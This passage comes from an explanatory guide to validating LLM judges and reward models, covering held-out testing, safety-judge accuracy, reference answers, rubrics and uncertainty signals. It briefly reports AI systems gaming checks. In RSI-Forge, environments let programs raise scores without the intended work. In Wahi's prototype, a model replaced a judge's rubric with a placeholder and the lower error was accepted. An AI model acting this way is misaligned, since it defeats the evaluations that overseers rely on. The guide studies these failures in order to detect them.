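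The third measure, *QuestionGen*, compares a judge's accuracy on problems it had never seen with its accuracy on new solutions to problems from its training data. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen problems, and the largest judge's accuracy dropped the most. The most likely reason is that a judge can learn the answer to a problem from seeing several right and wrong solutions to it. That would make the score on familiar problems too high, rather than the score on new ones unusually low. The unseen problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so this test is much easier than one on a new subject.

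Anyone who splits labelled data should therefore keep all the answers to one question in the same set. If the support company puts one answer to a question about kettle returns in the training set and another in the test set, the judge can use what it learned about the first to grade the second.

The first version of the study covered only mathematics. A later version adds MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and psychology. The results went in the same direction, but the losses were smaller. The largest judge gained 4.4 points from retraining with the combined recipe, and Ministral-8B gained 3.2. Both datasets have answer keys, so the study doesn't show what happens to judgements of tone or helpfulness. All the judges were small and specially trained. A large model that judges from written instructions hasn't learned from any particular chatbot's answers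 in this way, though its owner probably used some chatbots' answers to test and adjust the instructions.

### Safety judges near chance

Safety researchers use judges to decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Developers usually validate these judges on a fixed set of outputs, then use them on other models and subjects, and under test conditions that distort how the outputs read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four such judges with human labels under these conditions. Four open models responded to 100 harmful requests, and people rated each output from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful.

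Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Guessing would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Accuracy depended on which model had written the output and how the researchers had prompted it. On unaltered requests, one judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Each combination of model and prompting method had about 137 outputs on average, so each figure has a margin of error of around eight points, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

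Moving the pass mark wouldn't have helped. A judge should score a harmful output above a harmless one much more than half the time, but one of the judges, JailJudge, did so between 48% and 64% of the time on Llama's outputs, depending on the test condition.

These figures cover only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers saved money by collecting human labels only for those. That removed nearly all the easy cases, so the figures don't show that safety judges are wrong about half of everything they read. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge gets right and 100 get flagged. A judge that is right on 55 of the flagged outputs is 55% accurate on those and 95.5% accurate overall, so a developer and a critic could correctly report very different figures for the same judge.

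Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how many harmful ones it missed. It also can't show how much of the low accuracy comes from unfamiliar outputs, because Schwinn and colleagues didn't test the judges on familiar outputs selected in the same way. The plain requests are the closest thing to a familiar condition, and for Llama they were among the hardest to judge. The labelling standard may also have lowered accuracy. People labelled an output harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a judge that looked for usable instructions would have scored lower.

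Some of the paper's numbers contradict one another. It gives the number of labelled outputs as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger figure is probably right, because it is the sum of the two batches the researchers describe. More seriously, the paper gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The two percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that outputs became rarer as the harmfulness rating rose. If so, StrongREJECT's flags were right 22% of the time instead of 78%. Anyone who wants to use that rate to correct a published result would need to recalculate it from the released data. The near-chance results for the plain requests are more reliable, because they come from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

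The researchers also propose a benchmark of only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. The starting figure is 57% in the text but 53% in a caption. Picking the best 41 of 100 requests would raise the average even if the differences between them were due to chance, so the 70% needs confirming on new outputs. The smaller benchmark would also not test judges on the kinds of harm they find hard to recognise.

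### When the same answer suits one person and not another

The standard for a good answer can change even when the question and the answers are familiar. Zhou and Li (2026) tested in *RMGAP* whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for. They had language models write four answers, in clearly different styles, to each of a set of ordinary questions in four areas. They then had a language model write a request to suit each answer. For the meaning of "armed robbery", one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation to use in a community workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to give the highest score to the answer that fits the request.

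A reward model that ignores the request always chooses the same one of the four answers, so it is right exactly 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models and judging methods that Zhou and Li tested was right 49.27% of the time. A model would get about the same score if it followed the request in about 32% of cases and otherwise chose the same answer regardless of the request (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.25 = 0.49).

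| Evaluator | Picks the best of four | Picks the better of two | Same ranking for three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 31.1% | 55.4% | 58.8% |

The top two models were almost equally accurate, though the first is about thirty times larger, but they handled rewording differently. Each request came in three wordings with the same meaning, and Qwen3-235B ranked the four answers identically for all three only 16% of the time. This measure is strict, because even swapping the two worst answers counts as a change. High consistency is weak evidence of accuracy here too, since the third model in the table was the most consistent of the three but only slightly more accurate than guessing.

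Skywork scored highest on general chat (56%) and lowest on mathematics and code (42%). Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the low score doesn't reflect a failure to recognise wrong solutions. They suggest that derivations leave less room for style, so the differences between answers are harder to detect.

The benchmark has no human score, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful person would come. Language models wrote the requests and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. Some requests may suit two of the answers equally well. The tests were only in English. Still, 49% is low enough to matter to the support company if it starts selling to electricians as well as householders. A reward model trained on the old comparisons could keep choosing answers that the company's raters preferred for householders, which might be too basic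 for electricians.

### Holding out whole groups

To test how well an evaluator works on new kinds of data, the company can hold out a group of its existing data, such as every answer about one product line, while developing the evaluator, and then test the evaluator on that group. If the evaluator is a reward model, the company trains it without the group. If it is an LLM judge that works from written instructions, the company doesn't use the group to write the instructions, choose examples or set the pass mark.

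Three kinds of group match the changes that the company is likely to face:

- A topic or product line stands in for the next product launch. The company holds out each one in turn.
- A responding model stands in for the next chatbot. If the company has ever used two chatbots, it can develop the judge on one and test it on the other.
- A period of time stands in for everything that changes at once. The company develops the judge on answers up to March and tests it on those from April onwards. A random split would let it learn from June and sit a test on May.

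The company should report the worst group as well as the average, with a range that shows how precise each figure is. Suppose it holds out five product lines in turn and tests the judge on 100 bad answers from each:

| Product line held out | Bad answers rejected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 76 of 100 | 67–83% |
| Vacuum cleaners | 73 of 100 | 64–81% |
| Toasters | 72 of 100 | 63–80% |
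| Heaters | 71 of 100 | 61–79% |
| Coffee machines | 58 of 100 | 48–67% |

The average is 70%, the same as in the monthly check, but the judge misses many more bad answers about coffee machines. Some line always has the lowest rate, partly by chance. If the true rate were 70% for all five lines, the lowest of five results would still average about 65%, and the lowest of twenty about 61%. A 99% interval roughly allows for picking the worst of five, and for coffee machines it runs from 45% to 70%, so a real weakness is likely but not certain. The company should check another hundred bad answers about coffee machines before rewriting the judge's instructions.

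Five product lines are also a small sample, however many answers the company checks from each. If the next product line were drawn at random from the same population as these five, the judge would have a one in six chance of doing worse on it than on any of them. The risk is higher for very unusual products. Holding out product lines therefore gives the company an idea of how much accuracy can vary, but the company still has to check the judge's accuracy on the new one.

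### Checking the new product

Before the launch, the company's staff can write a hundred questions that customers might ask about the new product, have the chatbot answer them, and have someone who knows the product label the answers. These questions will be tidier than real ones, so the company should use them only to catch large problems and then replace them with customers' questions.

After the launch, the company labels a random sample of 200 of the month's 500 answers about the product. About 100 will be bad. The judge rejects 50 of them, which gives a specificity of 50% with a 95% interval of 40–60%. The usual 70% is well outside that range, so the company knows the judge is worse on this product. The judge passes 90 of the 100 good answers, with an interval of 83–94%, so there is no sign of a change in sensitivity.

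Even 90 labelled answers would probably have been enough. If 45 of them were bad, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, it would need nearly 700 bad answers, and the product generates only 250 a month. The company has to decide how large a fall would matter before it decides how many answers to label.

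The labelled answers can also help explain the problem. If the judge rejects nearly all the short bad answers and hardly any of the long ones, it is probably relying on length. If it misses both kinds equally often, it may lack the facts about the product. Until the company has fixed the cause, it can have someone read every answer about the new product that the judge passes, which is about 350 a month.

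### Retesting when the chatbot changes

If the company replaces its chatbot, it shouldn't use the judge's old error rates in any report about the new chatbot until someone has checked them on the new chatbot's answers. The company can copy Singh and colleagues' design and have the old and new chatbots answer the same few hundred customer questions. Raters label both sets of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and the company compares the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the two sets. Because the questions are the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the answers.

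This test needs more labels if the new chatbot is better. If 90% of its answers are good, 300 answers will include only about 30 bad ones. A judge that rejects 21 of those has a measured specificity of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 83%. Finding 100 bad answers would take about 1,000 labels.

The same retest makes sense after anything that changes how the answers read, such as new instructions to the chatbot, a new length limit, or an update by the chatbot's provider. It is most urgent after the company has trained the chatbot using the judge's scores.

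## Giving the evaluator reference answers, tools and rubrics

The support company's judge rejects only half of the bad answers about the new product. If it lacks the facts about the product, better marking instructions won't help much, but the product manual might. The company could also give the judge correct answers to compare against, tools for looking things up or running code, or a rubric. Each kind of help removes some errors but can cause new ones.

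### Grading answers to questions the judge gets wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table shows the judges' agreement (κ) with the human verdicts when they graded one answer at a time.

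| Judge | Did it answer the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. Those questions are also harder and have a different mix of right and wrong answers, which affects κ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because they use the same questions. There, a human reference raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.16 to 0.81. With that reference, Qwen, a much smaller model, also judged better than GPT-4o did without one.

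The people who marked the finance answers saw the same references as the judge, so a mistake in a reference could have misled both. Such mistakes are unlikely to have had much effect here, because the professionals checked each reference. The risk would be greater with the original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 wrote. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of those 40 references and corrected them before the experiment.

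They also tested bad references, using questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over the five judges, κ was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference to some other question. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that a person had edited to be wrong, mostly because judges marked correct answers as wrong. With references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified, κ was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. A company can therefore let a model draft its references, as long as someone who knows the subject checks every one.

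LLM judges can be too generous or too strict. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) supports the claim in its title with experiments in three languages. The LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, was too strict. Two people with the official answers checked its verdicts and found that it had wrongly passed 0.9% of answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, or 15% of the answers it should have passed. Some of the wrongly failed answers were correct but less specific than the judge required.

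### Stronger judges and wrong references

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from around 2024. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5, follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers replaced the right answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For example, they changed the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. The judges' task was to grade against the reference, so they should pass an answer naming Joyce John II.

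On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading answers against a reference fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 60 points. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the researchers chose a wrong reference that agreed with the judge's own mistaken answer, so the judges could do the task but were overriding references that contradicted their own answers.

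Lee and colleagues' figures show that some newer judges largely escape the problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Within the Qwen family, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, but the version that reasons before answering lost 14. The paper still concludes that more capable judges don't escape the problem, because larger Qwen models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

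Overriding a reference is a mistake only when the reference is right. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges detected a wrong reference, ignored it and graded correctly. A judge like GPT-5, which follows nearly any reference, will grade well when a fact has changed since its training and badly when the reference is out of date. Suppose that 50 of the support company's 500 checked good answers give the new 14-day return deadline, and the judge passes 45 of them. If the policy page in its prompt still lists 30 days, the judge will fail all 50, and its sensitivity will drop from 90% to 81%. It will also pass bad answers that promise 30 days. The company could allow a third verdict, "the reference looks wrong", and send those cases to a person.

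### Source documents

A reference shows the judge one good answer, while a source document shows what the answer's claims should rest on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared the two by changing only what the judge saw, with the same judge and instructions throughout. In one example, a chatbot had retrieved three passages and told a user that the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

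The paper's most dependable comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Youden's J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it. (The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2.) Supplying the document made far more difference than switching from Gemini to Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much. The benefit was much smaller on a separate set of long-document summaries, where balanced accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.0%.

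It seems natural to supply both a source and a reference, but on news summaries this backfired. The researchers had Gemini look for factual errors in individual sentences:

| What the judge saw with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% |

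A good summary can include a fact that the reference summary leaves out, but the judge seems to have treated such facts as errors even when the article it was given supported them. The reference helped more than the source on questions with only one right answer, where balanced accuracy was 65% with neither, 85% with the source and 92% with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer usually repeats it.

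Giving a judge the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. On answers without errors, Gemini made an average of 12.4 false complaints when it saw no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with a source from another question. A judge that searches for its own documents runs the same risk if it finds the wrong page.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their findings come from a single run on one dataset with one family of judge. In one of these, showing the judge only the 11% of a source closest to the claims preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. In another, requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer. But they ran the news summary comparison three times, with similar results.

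The scoring is a more serious problem. When judges gave their criticisms in free text, a small language model decided whether each one matched an error that people had marked, and nobody audited its decisions. Supplying the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under the main matching rule, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The news summary figures also depend on this matching model, but the results for the 1,100 labelled claims don't. Of the predictions the researchers recorded in advance, they tested 81, and only 32 met the threshold they had set, so the paper's theory deserves less confidence than its simpler comparisons.

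### Rubrics

A rubric helps when the judge has the facts but not the standard for a good answer. In a single run on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and a list of requirements. They averaged each item's effect over the different orders in which the items could be added. The source accounted for the entire gain of 32 percentage points in errors found. The requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per sound answer. A rubric can therefore stop a judge from penalizing things nobody minds, but it can't supply missing facts, such as how long customers have to return a product.

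More detail isn't always better. On a test of following instructions, adding a list of 25 error types raised the share of errors the judge found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the judge's false alarm rate by 19 points.

A rubric can also hide a disagreement about what matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 marks. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and all three placed it in the tier for a correct final answer with acceptable reasoning. The examiners disagreed about whether reasoning can be acceptable without the decisive provision, and the tier's description doesn't settle that. Someone who saw only the judges' marks would miss this disagreement.

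It is hard to say how much an expert-written rubric improves accuracy. Forum AI's results don't show this clearly, because its judges and its answer key followed the same standards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a rubric to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to reference scores. The gains levelled off, and the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output.

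A shared rubric doesn't make several judges' errors independent, either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 verdicts that a specialised decision model got wrong on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Three LLM judges repeated its mistakes 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### Agents that gather their own evidence

Some answers can't be checked against any document the owner could supply beforehand. If the chatbot tells a customer "I have issued your refund", only the payment system shows whether it did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *agent-as-a-judge* for an evaluator that checks an answer before giving its verdict, for example by running code, reading files, querying a database or searching the web. Such an evaluator can catch false claims about the state of a system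 or about facts newer than its training, such as an updated drug dosage recommendation.

You et al. compared five agent evaluators on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks may understate the value of gathering evidence, because they mostly test agreement with people's preferences, which an evaluator can often predict without looking anything up. Still, the results give no good reason to pay for an agent when an ordinary judge already has the information it needs.

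A check can also run without errors but test the wrong thing. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn published papers into automatically scored research tasks, called environments. Of the environments accepted from the main run, 79% had needed at least one repair. A language model classified the repair records. In 66% of repairs, a check couldn't detect the failure it was meant to catch, and in 54% it inspected the wrong copy of the code. In 37%, a program could raise its score without doing the intended work. The support company's agent would make a similar mistake if it looked for the refund in a test copy of the payment system.

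The simplest protection is to plant known failures and see whether the evaluator catches them. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, does something similar for judges that see a model solution. For each case, the judges also grade the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the last two high marks isn't using the model solution properly. Testers should also read the judge's reasons, because a judge can easily object to the right document for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores the reason for each objection.

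### Ninety environments and an unequal comparison

Wang and colleagues also had one human expert and three AI agents score each of 90 finished environments from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The experts' overall average was 4.24 and the agents' was 4.54. The gap was widest on whether a task would still have room for improvement after any single idea, which the experts scored 3.09 and the agents 3.98.

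The agents may have missed shallow tasks because they had less information than the experts. The experts could see results from AI models that had attempted the tasks, and some cited those results in their reviews. If a model gets near the best possible score on its first attempt and later attempts don't improve on it, a reviewer can easily suspect that the task takes only one idea. An agent that reads only the instructions and code has to predict those results.

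The agents' marks were 0.30 points higher on average, so general leniency explains part of the gap and leaves about 0.6 points specific to this question. Dropping the most generous agent cut the panel's overall average to 4.39 but didn't remove the largest disagreements. Each environment had only one expert, so it is unknown how much two experts would have differed.

The researchers could test how much information matters by giving the agents the same results and having them rate the environments again. If the agents' score fell close to 3.09, showing judges those results in future would fix the problem. If it hardly changed, the problem would be skill or standards. Until someone runs that test, the comparison is poor evidence that agents are worse than experts at this kind of judgement. Future comparisons should give judges and people the same material, so that a difference in information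 can't explain a difference in scores.

### When a program should replace the judge

If a fixed rule captures exactly what matters, a program should apply it. Kumar and colleagues had chatbots respond to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format, and then revise their responses. The first responses met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that saw neither the instructions nor the requirements, the revised responses met only 70%. They met 87% when the chatbots were simply told to revise, 88% after feedback from a judge that saw the instructions, and 90% when the chatbots received the program's exact list of failures.

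On arithmetic problems, feedback from Gemini lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%, even though Gemini was given the problems, while feedback from an answer key raised it to 91%. In an exploratory test, feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 worked better than the key's, probably because it could explain the mistake, while the key's feedback showed only that there was one.

Wahi argues for deterministic checks, meaning fixed rules that give the same result every time, wherever an AI model rewrites a system's instructions to improve that system's score. In one of his prototypes, a model that was supposed to improve a code-quality judge replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the reference average than the judge's usual fours and fives, the average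 error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software kept the new version.

His later system applies a change only if it passes the fixed checks and an LLM also approves it, so the LLM can't override a failed check. The system then keeps the change only if the pass rate on training cases doesn't fall.

Wahi is more confident than his evidence justifies. His test sets contain between 9 and 100 cases, and he ran each only once, though repeat runs usually changed the result by no more than one case. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code repositories, and a model tuned to match their scores graded the rest. He admits that the LLM that approves changes can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other judge. His best example both supports and weakens his case, because the default score of 3 was itself a fixed rule.

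Another of Wahi's rules compares the passage a system extracts from a contract with the one a human reviewer marked. It divides the number of distinct words the passages share by the number of distinct words in either passage, and requires a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked a clause of 40 different words and the system returned only the 18 that mattered, the score would be 18/40, or 0.45, and a correct extraction would fail. Wahi reports failures of this kind.

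A fixed check is therefore most useful for enforcing a requirement that every good answer must meet. The support company could have a program find any return deadline in an answer and fail the answer if the deadline differs from the one in the policy database. Answers that pass would still go to the judge, since the rest of the answer could be wrong. The company would also need to test the program on labelled answers, or it may fail every reply that says "two weeks" instead of "14 days".

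## Finding doubtful verdicts without human labels

A program can check every return deadline against the policy database, but most of what the chatbot writes can't be looked up so easily, and people read only 1,000 of the month's 100,000 answers. To find doubtful verdicts on the other 99,000, the company can measure how confident the judge is, whether its verdict changes when it runs again, how different the case is from familiar ones, and whether other judges disagree.

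Computing these signals takes few or no human labels, but testing whether they predict errors requires some. Researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

### How confident the judge is

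A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. If a judge assigns 60% to "pass", 15% to "fail" and the rest to other words, its confidence in a pass is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. If the provider hides these probabilities, the company can prompt the judge for its confidence instead.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both kinds of confidence on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4-turbo's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.64, and its stated confidence had 0.55. The judge was overconfident by either measure, with an average gap of about 22 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance (0.5).

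Stated confidence seems to have become much more useful since then. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probabilities GPT-6 Astra stated had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, a set of answers that people or programs have labelled for made-up facts. These test sets differ from Jung's, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities and no text, scored about 0.88, 0.75 and 0.83 on the same sets.

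Even a judge with a good AUROC makes confident mistakes. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% of its errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%. Confidence also predicted JEV's errors less well when the worse answer was written more elaborately, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.84.

The worst results in the study came from 200 long responses that the judges had to check for made-up facts without a reference. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only 54–56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no help in finding its errors. Wrong labels could also produce this pattern, and Li and colleagues found many in another part of HaluEval. A person rechecked 26 short answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed with the label, and the evidence contradicted the label on 24.

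Developers often reduce overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant fitted on labelled cases. A constant of 2 turns 95% confidence into 81%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so if confidence didn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones before, it still won't. The constant may also not transfer to other tasks. For JEV, the best fit was 4.45 on HaluEval, which lowers confidence a lot, and 0.65 on RewardBench, which raises it. On new cases from the same benchmarks, scaling improved JEV's probabilities for HaluEval but made them worse for RewardBench and a third benchmark.

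*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why LLM judges have this problem. Training on the target cases with a suitable loss, such as the one used to train reward models, also produces calibrated probabilities, but a judge made from a general-purpose language model hasn't had that training. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a linear model to estimate confidence from the judge's internal activations, and reports better calibration than the methods it was compared with. This method requires access to those activations, which a company usually doesn't have when it uses a judge through another company's API.

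### Running the judge again

If a judge passes an answer in nine runs out of ten, the company can treat 90% as the judge's confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that this consistency correlates with accuracy, as word probabilities do. But repeated runs don't reveal the errors of a judge like JEV, which gave the same verdict in all 96 of Li and colleagues' repeat requests but was wrong on 21% of JudgeBench pairs.

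Changing the prompt between runs can reveal more than repeating the same prompt. In *Simulated Annotators*, a method from Jung and colleagues, the prompt includes five choices made by one human annotator, and the judge predicts that person's verdict on a new pair. The method repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to under 10.

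Most of the improvement in calibration came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating people with different tastes, which the method's name suggests, since the gap still fell to 11 points when the researchers gave the examples random labels. On summaries, though, real labels improved the AUROC noticeably more than random ones.

Jung and colleagues also had Mistral-7B write 20 explanations for each verdict and measured how much their meaning varied. This measure had an AUROC of 0.57 on chatbot answers, compared with 0.63 for Simulated Annotators, which needed only five short calls. On summaries, the two methods were almost equal.

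Swapping the order of two answers may reveal few additional doubtful verdicts once the company has a good confidence measure. The swap reversed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but flagging every verdict with confidence below 0.9 would have caught 92 of them.

### Distance from familiar cases

Low confidence can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that the evaluator was trained on too few similar cases. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar cases, but not much when the answers are about equally good. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a reward model that measures unfamiliarity separately from how close the answers are in quality.

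Their model reads a question with two answers and outputs a score difference g. It also turns its internal state for the pair into a list of numbers, φ, and computes

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ), where Σ⁻¹ = τI + the sum over training pairs of p(1 − p)φφᵀ

Here p is the probability the model gives to one of the answers in that training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ and τ are constants. Each training pair makes Σ smaller in the direction of its own φ. A new pair that resembles many training pairs therefore gets a u close to 1, and an unusual pair gets a larger u. The model then uses g/u as its score difference, which moves the probability towards 50%.

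In an example with a single feature, λ and τ both equal 1. If 100 training pairs have φ = 1 and p = 0.5, then Σ = 1/26 and a new pair with φ = 1 gets u = 1.02. With no training pairs, it would get u = 1.41. A score difference of 2 gives a probability of 88% with the training pairs and 80% without them. Since 80% is still fairly high for a kind of case absent from the training data, u itself is a better warning than the probability.

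Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences. On average, u was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench (which combines subtle errors with misleading style) than on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as u rose.

Measuring distance does not detect changes that don't show in the text, such as the company's shorter return period. It also does not detect shortcuts the model learned from familiar data, such as preferring long answers.

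The company can't compute u for an LLM judge it rents, because the formula requires the judge's internal state and training data. It could instead use a separate model to measure how similar each new answer is to the cases the company has already checked. If the similarity is low, the company has little evidence about how well the judge does on answers like that one, though the judge might still do well.

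### Disagreement among several judges

When several judges vote, the simplest sign of doubt is a split vote. *Vote entropy* measures the split:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges voting to pass. With natural logarithms, a 3–2 vote gives 0.67, a 4–1 vote gives 0.50 and a unanimous vote gives 0. *Predictive entropy* uses the same formula with the judges' average probability in place of the vote share. It can distinguish five judges who are each 55% sure of a pass from five who are each 99% sure, while vote entropy is zero for both panels.

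*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares these measures with a more elaborate score called SCUR. SCUR combines how divided the panel is, how poorly the other judges' answers predict each judge's answer, and how sensitive the verdict is to changes such as a new answer order. It ranks each value against those from unlabelled cases, and one extreme value is enough to give a case a high risk score. The table shows the AUROC for finding cases where the majority was wrong.

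| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Most of the gain over vote entropy on the three large benchmarks comes from using the judges' probabilities, which is easy to do. LLMEval² had only 40 test cases, so its figures are rough. The rankings are still useful in practice. On MMLU, 6% of the verdicts in the half with the lowest SCUR risk were wrong, compared with 23% of all verdicts.

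Vote entropy can't rank unanimous verdicts. SCUR did better than the other measures on cases where at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the wrong answer, and the only strong warning was a high estimated sensitivity to answer order. Ba and colleagues caution that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share a bias.

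Reward models can also form a panel, but their raw scores aren't comparable because each model may add its own constant to them. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust the spread of scores across an ensemble. Comparing each model's score differences between answers to the same question avoids the problem, because the constant cancels out.

### Why five judges may be worth one and a half

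Suppose n judges score an answer and the company averages their scores. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With independent errors, it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
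| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

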